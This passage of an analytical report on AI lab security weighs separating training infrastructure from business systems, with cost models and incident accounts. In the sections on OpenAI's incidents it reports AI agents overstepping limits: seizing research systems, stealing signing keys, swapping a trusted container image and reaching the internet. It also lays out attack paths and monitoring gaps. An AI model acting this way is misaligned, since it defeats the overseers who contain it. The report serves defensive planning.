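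Companies can break the rule by accident. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes an intruder who went from a help-desk computer to full control of an organisation's login system in under four hours, using the server meant to protect administrators' passwords. In attacks of this kind, the server is in tier 1 but tier 0 administrators also work through it, so anyone who becomes a tier 1 administrator controls the server and can collect tier 0 credentials as they pass through. A server that manages tier 0 therefore needs tier 0 protection. Similarly, a build system or package registry needs the same protection as the core if training machines run whatever it delivers.

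Microsoft's newer guidance replaces the tiers with planes. The control plane controls access, the management plane deploys and configures systems, and the workload plane holds applications and data. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* places models and intellectual property in the workload plane, where a sales database would also go. A lab that only adopted this scheme might protect its identity provider well without separating the weights from the sales records. The lab also needs to divide the workload plane, ideally with a separate identity provider and administrators for the systems that hold the weights.

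### How each barrier works and how it fails

If the office and the core have separate networks, an attacker on an office laptop can't reach the training clusters, even with a stolen core password. This separation fails when machines on both sides can reach the same service, as happened with OpenAI's package registry. It also fails if machines inside the boundary can change it. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents gained control of part of the research environment and set up new entry points in the company's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

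An engineer who maintains the core can have a second account and a second laptop used only for that work. If the second laptop has no email program, a deceptive email can't reach it, and someone who steals the engineer's office session can't use it to enter the core. But the separation fails if the engineer can reset the core password through the office mailbox, because an attacker who controls the mailbox can reset it too.

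Short-lived, narrow tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen login, but a thief who steals the key that signs the tokens can make new ones. The agents at OpenAI obtained the registry's signing key. On 19 July, agents in a different test found key material among leftover files and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the key would have prevented this, but shortening token lifetimes wouldn't have. Until early July, many research jobs also shared one registry login, which made it hard to shut out one job without shutting out the rest.

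For the most sensitive actions, a lab can also require a second person's approval. NIST's general security rules, which Thiergart and colleagues quote in their draft standard, suggest rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder. The draft adds that a lab can enforce the two-person requirement cryptographically, by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Approval adds little protection if the second person approves requests without reading them, which becomes likely when 50 arrive in a day.

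Code and data still have to cross the boundary, but the lab can use hardware that passes data in only one direction. A link that only lets data in can't carry weights out, but harmful code can still enter through it, so the lab inspects what arrives, automatically at first and then by hand if something looks suspicious. Inspection is much better at catching known malware than at catching a small deliberate error in a training program.

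Since all this traffic passes through a few crossing points, staff can monitor those far more closely than the office network. If a build account normally delivers 20 packages a day and never reads weights, its first attempt to read them should set off an alarm. Somebody then has to act on the alarm. At OpenAI, staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

Several barriers work best when they don't share a weakness. Suppose an attacker must get past four barriers and has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.16 per cent chance (0.2⁴) of getting past all four. If all four barriers rely on one identity provider, and the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking it over, the chance of getting past all four rises to about 5 per cent.

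### From an office account to a training job

Suppose an attacker steals a researcher's logged-in office session and wants the weights of an unreleased model. The table shows one plausible path to the weights and where each barrier would block it.

| Stage | What the attacker already has | What the attacker tries next | Barriers that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office account | Messages and documents | Open the code repository | Narrow tokens; a separate account and device for core code |
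| Code repository | Source code as well | Add code that copies weights | Approval by a second person |
| Build system | A harmful package | Deliver the package to the core | Inspection of incoming code; a build system without core credentials |
| Training job | Code running next to the weights | Send the weights out | A separate network; an egress limit; monitoring at the crossing point |

Hacktron's route into OpenAI ended at the code repository, where nobody accepted the team's proposed change. An attacker who gets that far can already read the source code, so the first row matters most for protecting algorithmic insights. If only the egress limit works, the weights stay inside the lab, but the attacker may already have learned much about how they were made.

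A wall around the core first obstructs an attacker at the stage in the third row, while zero trust adds a new check at every stage. Tiering matters most at the build system, because anyone who controls a machine that can start training jobs effectively controls those jobs. An administrator of the office network should therefore have no control over the build system.

### Changing the core's code without stealing anything

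An attacker who only wants to sabotage a model doesn't need to steal anything. A competitor's agent might alter the program that selects training data so that it quietly discards some of the best examples. The egress limit doesn't stop this because no weights leave. The separate network doesn't stop it either, because the lab itself brings the altered program into the core, so the attacker doesn't need to connect through an employee's account. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* warns that a lower plane can gain control of a higher one by abusing legitimate processes as well as through attacks, and a routine software update is one such process.

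A digital signature doesn't solve the problem either. Because the attacker changed the source code before the lab's own system built the package, the proof of origin can be genuine even though the package is harmful. The harmful packages in the TanStack attack also had genuine proof of origin.

OpenAI came close to a version of this attack. From 9 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the registry to replace a container image, a program packaged with everything it needs to run. The registry stored the agents' image under the name of a trusted one, so a machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement had worked but found no evidence that any machine ran the agents' image. The agents were trying to complete a security test, but a spy could use the same method on training software.

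The lab can guard against this kind of swap by having machines request each image by its cryptographic fingerprint instead of its name. Changing even one character of the image changes its fingerprint, so the machine rejects it. To detect a compromised build system, the lab can build the same source code on a second, independently run system and compare the results. Neither check finds harmful source code that somebody has approved. The lab depends on the reviewer to catch that, and the reviewer may miss a deliberate error or mistake it for an ordinary one.

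The lab can also train small models with the old and new code and compare them, but this may miss tampering that reduces quality only slightly, because the loss may be within normal variation. The lab should therefore record the code and data used in every run and save copies of the model during training. Suppose training costs $1 million a day, someone tampers with the code on day 20, and the lab notices on day 80. If the lab has a copy saved on day 20, just before the tampering, it loses 60 days and $60 million. Without records, it may not know which copies are safe and might have to start again.

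### What the SL5 draft requires at the boundary

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would block the generic attack path at its first step, because no office system connects to the sealed network. NIST's general rules include putting public-facing systems on a separate part of the network. The draft marks that rule as not applicable because the sealed network has no such systems.

Offices and data centres in different cities can belong to the same sealed network. Traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even several such devices could protect a long-distance link from an attack by a leading state.

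The rules for incoming data are the most relevant to sabotage. People review everything the screening in the staging area flags, or a sample large enough to judge how well the screening works. The lab also records which version of the screening software examined each item, so it can recheck old data when the software improves. Outside the weight enclaves, researchers can run code that hasn't had a full human review, as long as it stays on confined machines.

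For outgoing data, the draft combines the hardware cap with tests in which the lab tries to get information out. It doesn't specify how low the cap should be or how often to run the tests. A lab's own security chief or site manager would certify each site. The draft raises the question of whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

Once the network is sealed, an attacker's main remaining route in from business systems is the material the lab chooses to import. This makes ordinary hacking much harder, but the lab then relies heavily on screening that material, and Thiergart and colleagues consider screening inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

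### OpenAI's plan after the registry incident

OpenAI published a plan for its research systems on 26 August 2026. The plan is meant to contain AI agents, so it mainly covers what can leave the research network and includes little about how an intruder might enter through an employee's office account. Most of the measures would still hinder a human intruder who had reached the research network.

The technical report lists the measures under the heading "Changes made", but its wording shows that many were unfinished.

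| Part of the plan | What OpenAI reported as done or in force | What was still under way in August |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access | No access to the registry from research containers; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs | Narrowing outgoing access across the research clusters |
| Confined execution | High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with two separate layers of network isolation | Isolating or replacing the services that this code can still reach |
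| Regular testing | A review of the research environment, partly by OpenAI's own models | Tools for automatic, continuous testing |
| Monitoring | Wider monitoring of frontier models in training and tests; alerts to staff at any hour | A common standard for network monitoring; more sensors; a tool to stop tests across the company |

A virtual machine is software that imitates a separate computer, so that a program inside it can't normally touch the real one.

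The first part of the plan failed on 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published it, when a model in training reached the internet through an incorrect setting in DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses. The monitoring worked much better. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's claim that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to investigate.

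OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and restarted it on 1 October. In a statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training and had sent teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, but no easy route to the internet that the monitors would have missed. OpenAI set aside computing power to continue these tests, so it seems to have started carrying out the third part of the plan.

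The Tribune reports that by the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of Codex. The monitoring would cover the kind of account Hacktron took over, though OpenAI built it to detect misbehaving models, not human intruders. OpenAI also replayed the July incident and found that the new monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, although OpenAI already knew how the incident had unfolded when it ran the test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

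Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI itself. In the main outside check, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's safeguards for three weeks and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* (2026). Their work is better evidence than an internal review, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI has finished the measures it announced in August, including the company-wide shutdown tool and the common standard for network monitoring. OpenAI had promised both without confirming that they were complete.

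### What separation costs

According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet To Prevent Rogue Agents*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean stationing research teams at them. He also doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. The SL5 draft partly addresses his first point, because its sealed network can include remote offices, such as one in San Francisco. Researchers could stay in the city, but they would have to use the network in shielded rooms without phones or internet access.

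OpenAI has taken a much milder step, cutting off internet access for models in training but not for researchers. It gave the models a stored copy of part of the web to practise on. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Even this was hard to arrange. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained in September that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments, but thought the problem could be solved.

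Reviewing code also takes time. Suppose a lab's researchers make 2,000 changes a day to code that runs in the core, and a careful second review takes ten minutes. The reviews would take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people. Limiting them to the 5 per cent of changes that affect weights or outgoing data would reduce that to about two people, but the reviews would then not cover the sabotaged data-selection program from the earlier example.

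People find ways around barriers that delay them too long. A researcher who has waited two days for permission to use a data set may borrow a colleague's login. Managers take shortcuts too, such as administering every tier from one well-protected server to save money. UgurTGudekli advises against this because settings change over time and an attacker may know of an unfixed flaw. A lab can reduce the temptation by answering routine requests within an hour and reserving slow approvals for actions that could expose or alter the weights.

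The conflict is sharpest with AI agents. An engineer might want one agent to read a complaint in the office chat, correct the code, start a training job and post the result. That agent needs access on both sides of every barrier, so an intruder who can give it instructions may not have to break through any of them. Microsoft recommends applying the same access rules to agents as to people, and describes agents that have their own identities. A lab could therefore use one agent for office work and another for the core, with an employee passing requests between them. Ten five-minute handovers a day would take 50 minutes of an engineer's time. That delay is reasonable where an agent can start training jobs, but not where it only updates the company website.

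## How to divide security effort between the two

A lab's security engineers have limited time, so building barriers around the training clusters delays other work, such as checking vendors and replacing old logins. People who have considered the choice tend to favour one of three priorities: protecting the weights first, raising the standard of security everywhere, or assuming that the business systems will be breached and spending on separating them from the training infrastructure. These priorities overlap, and Anthropic acted on all three in 2026.

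### Protect the weights first

RAND's 2024 study and the SL5 draft both concentrate on model weights. The best argument for this is that a lab can't take back a copied model, while it can replace a stolen password, refund a customer or reissue a certificate. The weights also sit on a limited number of known servers, which are easier to guard than thousands of laptops and accounts. Some of the protection takes years to prepare, so a lab that waits until states want its models will start too late.

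In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic repeats its ASL-3 aim of protecting model weights against most attackers, but says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

It isn't clear from the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 whether this is the right priority. Intruders reached customer records, credentials, research discussions and some code, but neither company has reported a theft of weights. The weights may have been well protected, few capable attackers may have tried to take them, or a careful thief may have gone unnoticed.

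### Raise the floor everywhere

Anthropic argues for broad improvement in the same roadmap, where it describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Under the heading "Leveling up across the board", it plans a large number of improvements in many areas and aims to complete a strong majority by 1 July 2027. It sees these improvements mainly as a way to protect its weights and training.

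Cathedral, whose agents got into Anthropic's sales and personnel systems, holds a similar view. TechRadar quotes its warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Cathedral sells security services, but its break-in at Anthropic supports the warning. A higher standard everywhere also protects customers and employees, who are harmed when their details leak even if the intruder gets no further.

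The weakest-link argument is a problem for Anthropic's own target. If a lab completes 85 of 100 improvements, an attacker can still exploit a weakness that one of the other 15 would have fixed. The plan works best if the lab fixes the easiest ways in first, so that the remaining ones take more skill or money to exploit. Anthropic sensibly leaves some details out of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge the order in which it fixes weaknesses.

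### Assume the business systems will fall

NIST's zero trust guide assumes an intruder is already inside the network, which is realistic for a lab with many suppliers. If a lab uses 100 outside services, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during the year, the chance of at least one break-in is 63 per cent. Halving the risk at every supplier would take enormous effort and still leave a 39 per cent chance. The lab may do better to ensure that an intruder who breaks into a supplier can't reach anything important at the lab.

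OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is designing its own systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at the same time before anything catastrophic could happen.

Separating the training infrastructure from the business systems slows researchers down and does not protect the records and messages those systems already hold. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed a project to test them and moved the staff to broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

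By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had not concentrated on matching physical security, but it planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon. Anthropic hasn't published the results. They would be unusually useful, because much of the argument over separation is about lost productivity, which nobody outside the labs can measure.

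### What the economic models recommend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) studies how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. The expected loss is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the damage it would do. Spending on security reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, but each additional dollar reduces it by less. The company should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

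For example, a lab might expect to lose $20 million a year through its business systems, and find that spending *z* million dollars cuts this to 20/(1 + *z*) million. The first million then saves $10 million, the second $3.3 million and the third $1.7 million. The fourth saves $1 million, which only covers its cost. The best budget is about $3.5 million, even though the lab would still expect to lose about $4.5 million a year.

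Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of curves they examined, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing more, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains. In the example, this limit is $7.4 million.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a company shouldn't always start with its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much. Protecting moderately vulnerable information may give a better return. For example, a public forum that accepts files from strangers could be too hard to secure fully. The lab should then spend the money on limiting what the forum's logins can access.

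The 37 per cent limit is less reliable against attackers who respond to incentives. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains and finds that the original model generally recommends too little spending. In some cases, a rational defender might spend as much as the full potential loss.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a repeated contest in which the attacker uses the cheapest profitable method each round. If the defender blocks it, the attacker moves to the next cheapest. Similarly, when British banks began to require PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present.

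In one simulation, a company faced 25 possible threats to an asset worth $1 million and lost $25,000 per successful attack. It was moderately unsure which attacks were cheapest to carry out. If it had to choose all its defences at the start, it did best to buy 12. If it could add more later, it did best to start with nine and see what attackers did.

| | All defences chosen at the start | Defences added as attacks occur |
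|---|---|---|
| Defences bought at the start | 12 | 9 |
| Rounds with a successful attack | 2.4 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| Return on security spending | 31.2 per cent | 52.8 per cent |

Waiting made sense in the model because each attack cost only 2.5 per cent of the asset's value. That assumption fits payment fraud or a break-in at a survey tool fairly well, and a lab can reasonably learn from such incidents as they happen. It does not fit weight theft, where the first successful attack may take everything. The model therefore supports fixing some peripheral problems after they appear, but not waiting to fix problems in the core.

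Another approach uses an attack graph, a map with an arrow from one system to another wherever an intruder who controls the first can attack the second. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) studied where on the graph to spend a fixed budget. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a defender with one valuable target can do no better than to spend the whole budget on the minimum cut, the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every path to the target.

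Suppose an attacker can start from a forum, a vendor or a laptop, all three lead to one build system, and only the build system leads to the core. In the model, spending *x* units on an arrow reduces the attacker's chance of getting through it to e⁻ˣ, and the attacker takes the easiest path. If the lab has three units and puts one on the arrow from each starting point, the attacker has a 37 per cent chance of reaching the core. If it puts all three on the arrow from the build system to the core, the chance is 5 per cent.

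However, the lab has to know where the crossings are. If a package registry provides a second way into the core, the best plan is to put 1.5 units into each crossing, which leaves the attacker a 22 per cent chance of success. If the lab doesn't know about the registry and puts everything into the build system's crossing, the attacker goes through the registry and, in this model, always succeeds.

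Abdallah and colleagues also examined defenders who, as people tend to, overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. Such defenders spread their money too widely. In one of their graphs, a single way in splits into two parallel routes that rejoin before the target. If a defender has three units to spend and a fairly strong bias, their formula puts one unit on each of the two arrows that every attack must cross and a quarter on each of the four parallel ones. An attacker then has about an 8 per cent chance of success, compared with 5 per cent against an unbiased defender. This is a mathematical result, not an experiment with security managers.

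The minimum cut favours separation partly because of the theorem's assumptions. One is that only the target has any value, so the theft of salary records or customers' details counts as no loss. The others are that a unit of spending works equally well on every arrow and that all paths are equally easy for an attacker before the lab spends anything.

### An invented example

A simple formula can account for losses in both the business systems and the core. The numbers below are invented, and the losses are in millions of dollars.

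Yearly loss = p·Lp + p·q·r·Lc + d·r·Lc

- p is the yearly chance of a breach of the periphery.
- q is the chance that the intruder then crosses to the core.
- r is the chance that the core's own controls fail.
- d is the yearly chance of a direct attack on the core.
- Lp and Lc are the losses from a breach of the periphery and of the core.

If p is 0.4, q is 0.1, r is 0.2, d is 0.02, Lp is 50 and Lc is 10,000, the lab expects to lose 140 a year. Of that, 20 is lost within the business systems, 80 to intruders who cross from them to the core, and 40 to direct attacks on the core. Crossings account for more than half the expected loss, even though one succeeds only about once in 125 years.

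| Change | Yearly loss if Lp is 50 | Yearly loss if Lp is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 140 | 320 |
| Halve p (fewer breaches of the periphery) | 90 | 180 |
| Halve q (better separation) | 100 | 280 |
| Halve r (better core controls) | 80 | 260 |

If a breach of the business systems costs 50, the lab should improve its core controls first, because they stop intruders on both routes to the weights. If the breach costs 500, the lab should secure the business systems first.

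The order of p and r changes when Lp is 100. Halving either one saves 40 on the crossing route, so their order depends on the other savings. Halving p also halves the loss within the business systems, and halving r also halves the loss from direct attacks. These additional savings are equal when 0.4 × Lp equals 40.

A lab with research secrets in its chat and shared documents is closer to the case in the second column. It could also reduce Lp by moving those secrets out of the office software. If that cut Lp from 500 to 50, the yearly loss would fall by 180, which is more than it would fall if the lab halved any one of the three probabilities.

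Separation never comes first in the table, because halving q reduces only the loss from the crossing route, and halving p or r reduces that loss by just as much. The case for separation therefore depends on it costing less or cutting q by much more than half. Both are plausible. At the lower value of Lp, cutting q by 90 per cent reduces the loss to 68, a bigger reduction than halving r gives. Costs could also change the order. If halving p cost 30 a year, halving q 10 and halving r 40, the net savings would be 20, 30 and 20 respectively, and separation would come first.

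The best choice also changes as the lab spends. Once halving r has reduced the loss to 80, halving p would save another 30, and so would halving r again. A lab that never repeated the calculation would probably keep strengthening whatever it had started with.

The formula's biggest weakness is that its probabilities are guesses. A lab with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a direct attack has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent instead. The difference matters because if d were 0.1 per cent, the lab should secure the business systems first even with Lp at 50.

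The formula also treats q and r as independent, which is wrong if one identity provider protects both the crossing and the core. In the worst case, r rises to 1 on the crossing route, which raises the total loss from 140 to 460.

Attackers may also switch routes. If the lab halves p and attackers turn to direct attacks, d might double to 0.04. The loss would then be 130, and the lab would save 10 instead of the 50 it expected. Better core controls are less affected because they work on both routes, though a spy might try to bribe someone who can get past them.

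### Where labs have put their people

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a lab has moved staff. In early April, its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its use of AI agents had outgrown the usual access controls.

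The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, three months of 150 engineers' time would cost about $19 million, not including the cost of delaying products.

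Anthropic reports that it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services. Most of these changes protect the core or separate systems from one another, although reducing access to customer data also helps protect the periphery.

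None of the listed results concerns business software from vendors, which Cathedral's agents breached in under 12 hours that October. Anthropic may still have chosen well, because it says Cathedral did not reach source code or weights, though it isn't clear how hard Cathedral tried. Anthropic acknowledges a different gap in tests of its models, especially those run by outside firms, where its models broke into real organisations.

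OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Neither company has published its security budget or how it divides that budget between training infrastructure and business systems. The figure of 150 covers reliability and privacy as well as security, so it doesn't show which priority Anthropic favoured.

Anthropic's later plans suggest more spending on the core. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the platforms its models run on, because it is building more of its own data centres. It also now signs all internal traffic that carries its models' tokens, as part of a project to check that outputs come from the right weights. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault so far.

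### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI has reduced the labour that some attacks require. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, mostly with freely available hacking tools. People still decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. But if staff time is an attacker's main constraint, this much automation could let the same team run five to ten times as many operations.

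The models have improved a lot since that campaign. Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI models for the campaign that got it into OpenAI. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hacktron's argument that complicated code no longer protects ordinary companies, because an attacker can use a model to turn a flaw into a reliable attack.

Brockman accepts that attackers will soon find old flaws in many systems, but thinks AI may give defenders a lasting advantage because they can use the same models to find and fix those flaws. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and Brockman hopes models will make it practical to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. AI already does the first check of almost all of OpenAI's security alerts, which leaves staff more time for difficult cases.

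Brockman tried the idea on his personal website. In about 15 minutes, a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 problems, such as an outdated code library and settings that let others forge emails from him. It fixed them in about an hour. He notes that many of the flaws probably weren't exploitable alone, though an attacker might have combined them.

A lab's systems are much harder to fix than a simple website with one owner. Brockman's model could move the site to a different hosting company without consulting anyone, whereas a change to a lab's login system might lock out thousands of people. A mathematical proof also covers only the behaviour somebody specified, so it wouldn't help if the specification gave a forum's login tokens too much access.

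Brockman also has a commercial interest in his advice because OpenAI offers the security tools he recommends, but he tells readers to consider competitors' tools too. He acknowledges the main difficulty with giving defenders a head start. OpenAI at first released its strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies then published models just a few months behind, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

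Anthropic has some evidence that automated testing can give defenders results quickly. It compared an AI system with bug bounty participants who tried to get past its safeguards against help with biological weapons. The AI system matched or beat the best human result in all 24 comparisons and took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The tests covered a model's safeguards, not a company network. An attacker could build a similar system, but a lab can run its own before release, when attackers don't yet have access to the model.

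Small changes in the balance could have large effects because an intruder has to succeed at several steps in a row. In the invented example with Lp at 50, doubling all four probabilities raises the yearly loss from 140 to 840, and halving them reduces it to 30.

The advantage probably differs between the two kinds of system. A lab can fix a flaw in its own code the same day but has to wait for a vendor to fix one in a product it buys, while an attacker can exploit either flaw immediately. As long as labs have to wait for vendors' fixes, AI strengthens the case for separating vendors' software from everything valuable.

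Even if a lab expects AI to make defence cheaper, it has reason to fix known flaws without waiting, since attackers already have the tools to find them. Brockman advises companies to start now with systems on the internet, logins and the automated systems that deliver code. A lab might be justified in postponing an expensive monitoring product that AI will soon replace. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), which extends the Gordon–Loeb model over several periods, finds that an expected change in technology could in theory lower the best level of investment.

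### What the law already requires

The law requires some security spending. The broadest rule for training infrastructure is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly the most capable ones) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate", but providers may rely on codes of practice to show that they comply.

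| What the rule protects | Rule | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models and their physical infrastructure | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provide adequate cybersecurity |
| Unreleased model weights | California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that includes the lab's security practices |
| Personal data of customers and staff | Data-protection laws, such as the EU's GDPR | Provide security that suits the risk, and report many breaches |
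| Card data | PCI DSS, an industry standard | Meet detailed technical requirements |

Article 55 plainly covers training clusters and the serving fleet, but it is less clear whether it covers a sales database or a help desk. A regulator could argue that protecting a model includes protecting any login system an intruder could use to reach it, which would extend the rule to the identity provider.

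California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish frameworks explaining how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by their own staff. The law makes labs' promises public and binding but lets each lab choose its level of protection, so two labs with very different defences could both comply.

Data-protection law applies much more to the business systems than to the training infrastructure, because the business systems contain most of the names, addresses and account records. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company that breaks the security rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a lab with a turnover of €10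 billion is €200 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a fine of that size would by itself raise Lp enough to put the business systems first in the invented example.

### Who protects research secrets

None of these rules fits research secrets well. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act suggests that providers could secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", but a recital only helps courts interpret a law and doesn't impose a duty. The passage is also about protecting models, not the commercial value of a training recipe. Data-protection law covers only personal data.

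In the United States and the EU, trade-secret law gives the owner a claim against a thief only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A lab that posts a training recipe where every employee can read it may therefore weaken its case. But the law doesn't require the lab to protect the recipe, and a lawsuit is little use against a foreign intelligence service.

The choice is therefore largely up to the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection and against whom. Research secrets can also go unprotected because responsibility is split between two teams. The team that guards the weights looks after clusters and storage, while the IT department looks after chat and documents but may not know which messages matter. A research leader can tell IT which projects are sensitive, and someone then needs the authority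 to restrict those projects' channels even when researchers complain.

A lab's own interest may not lead it to spend enough on security. Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's losses, and that the public may need to step in where weak security harms others. If a hostile state steals a training technique, the lab might lose some sales, while other people face whatever the state does with the AI it trains. A lab that leaves that harm out of Lp and Lc will spend too little even if it calculates everything else correctly. Governments may also have to help with the most expensive measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the protection needed against the most capable states could require government support and years of preparation.
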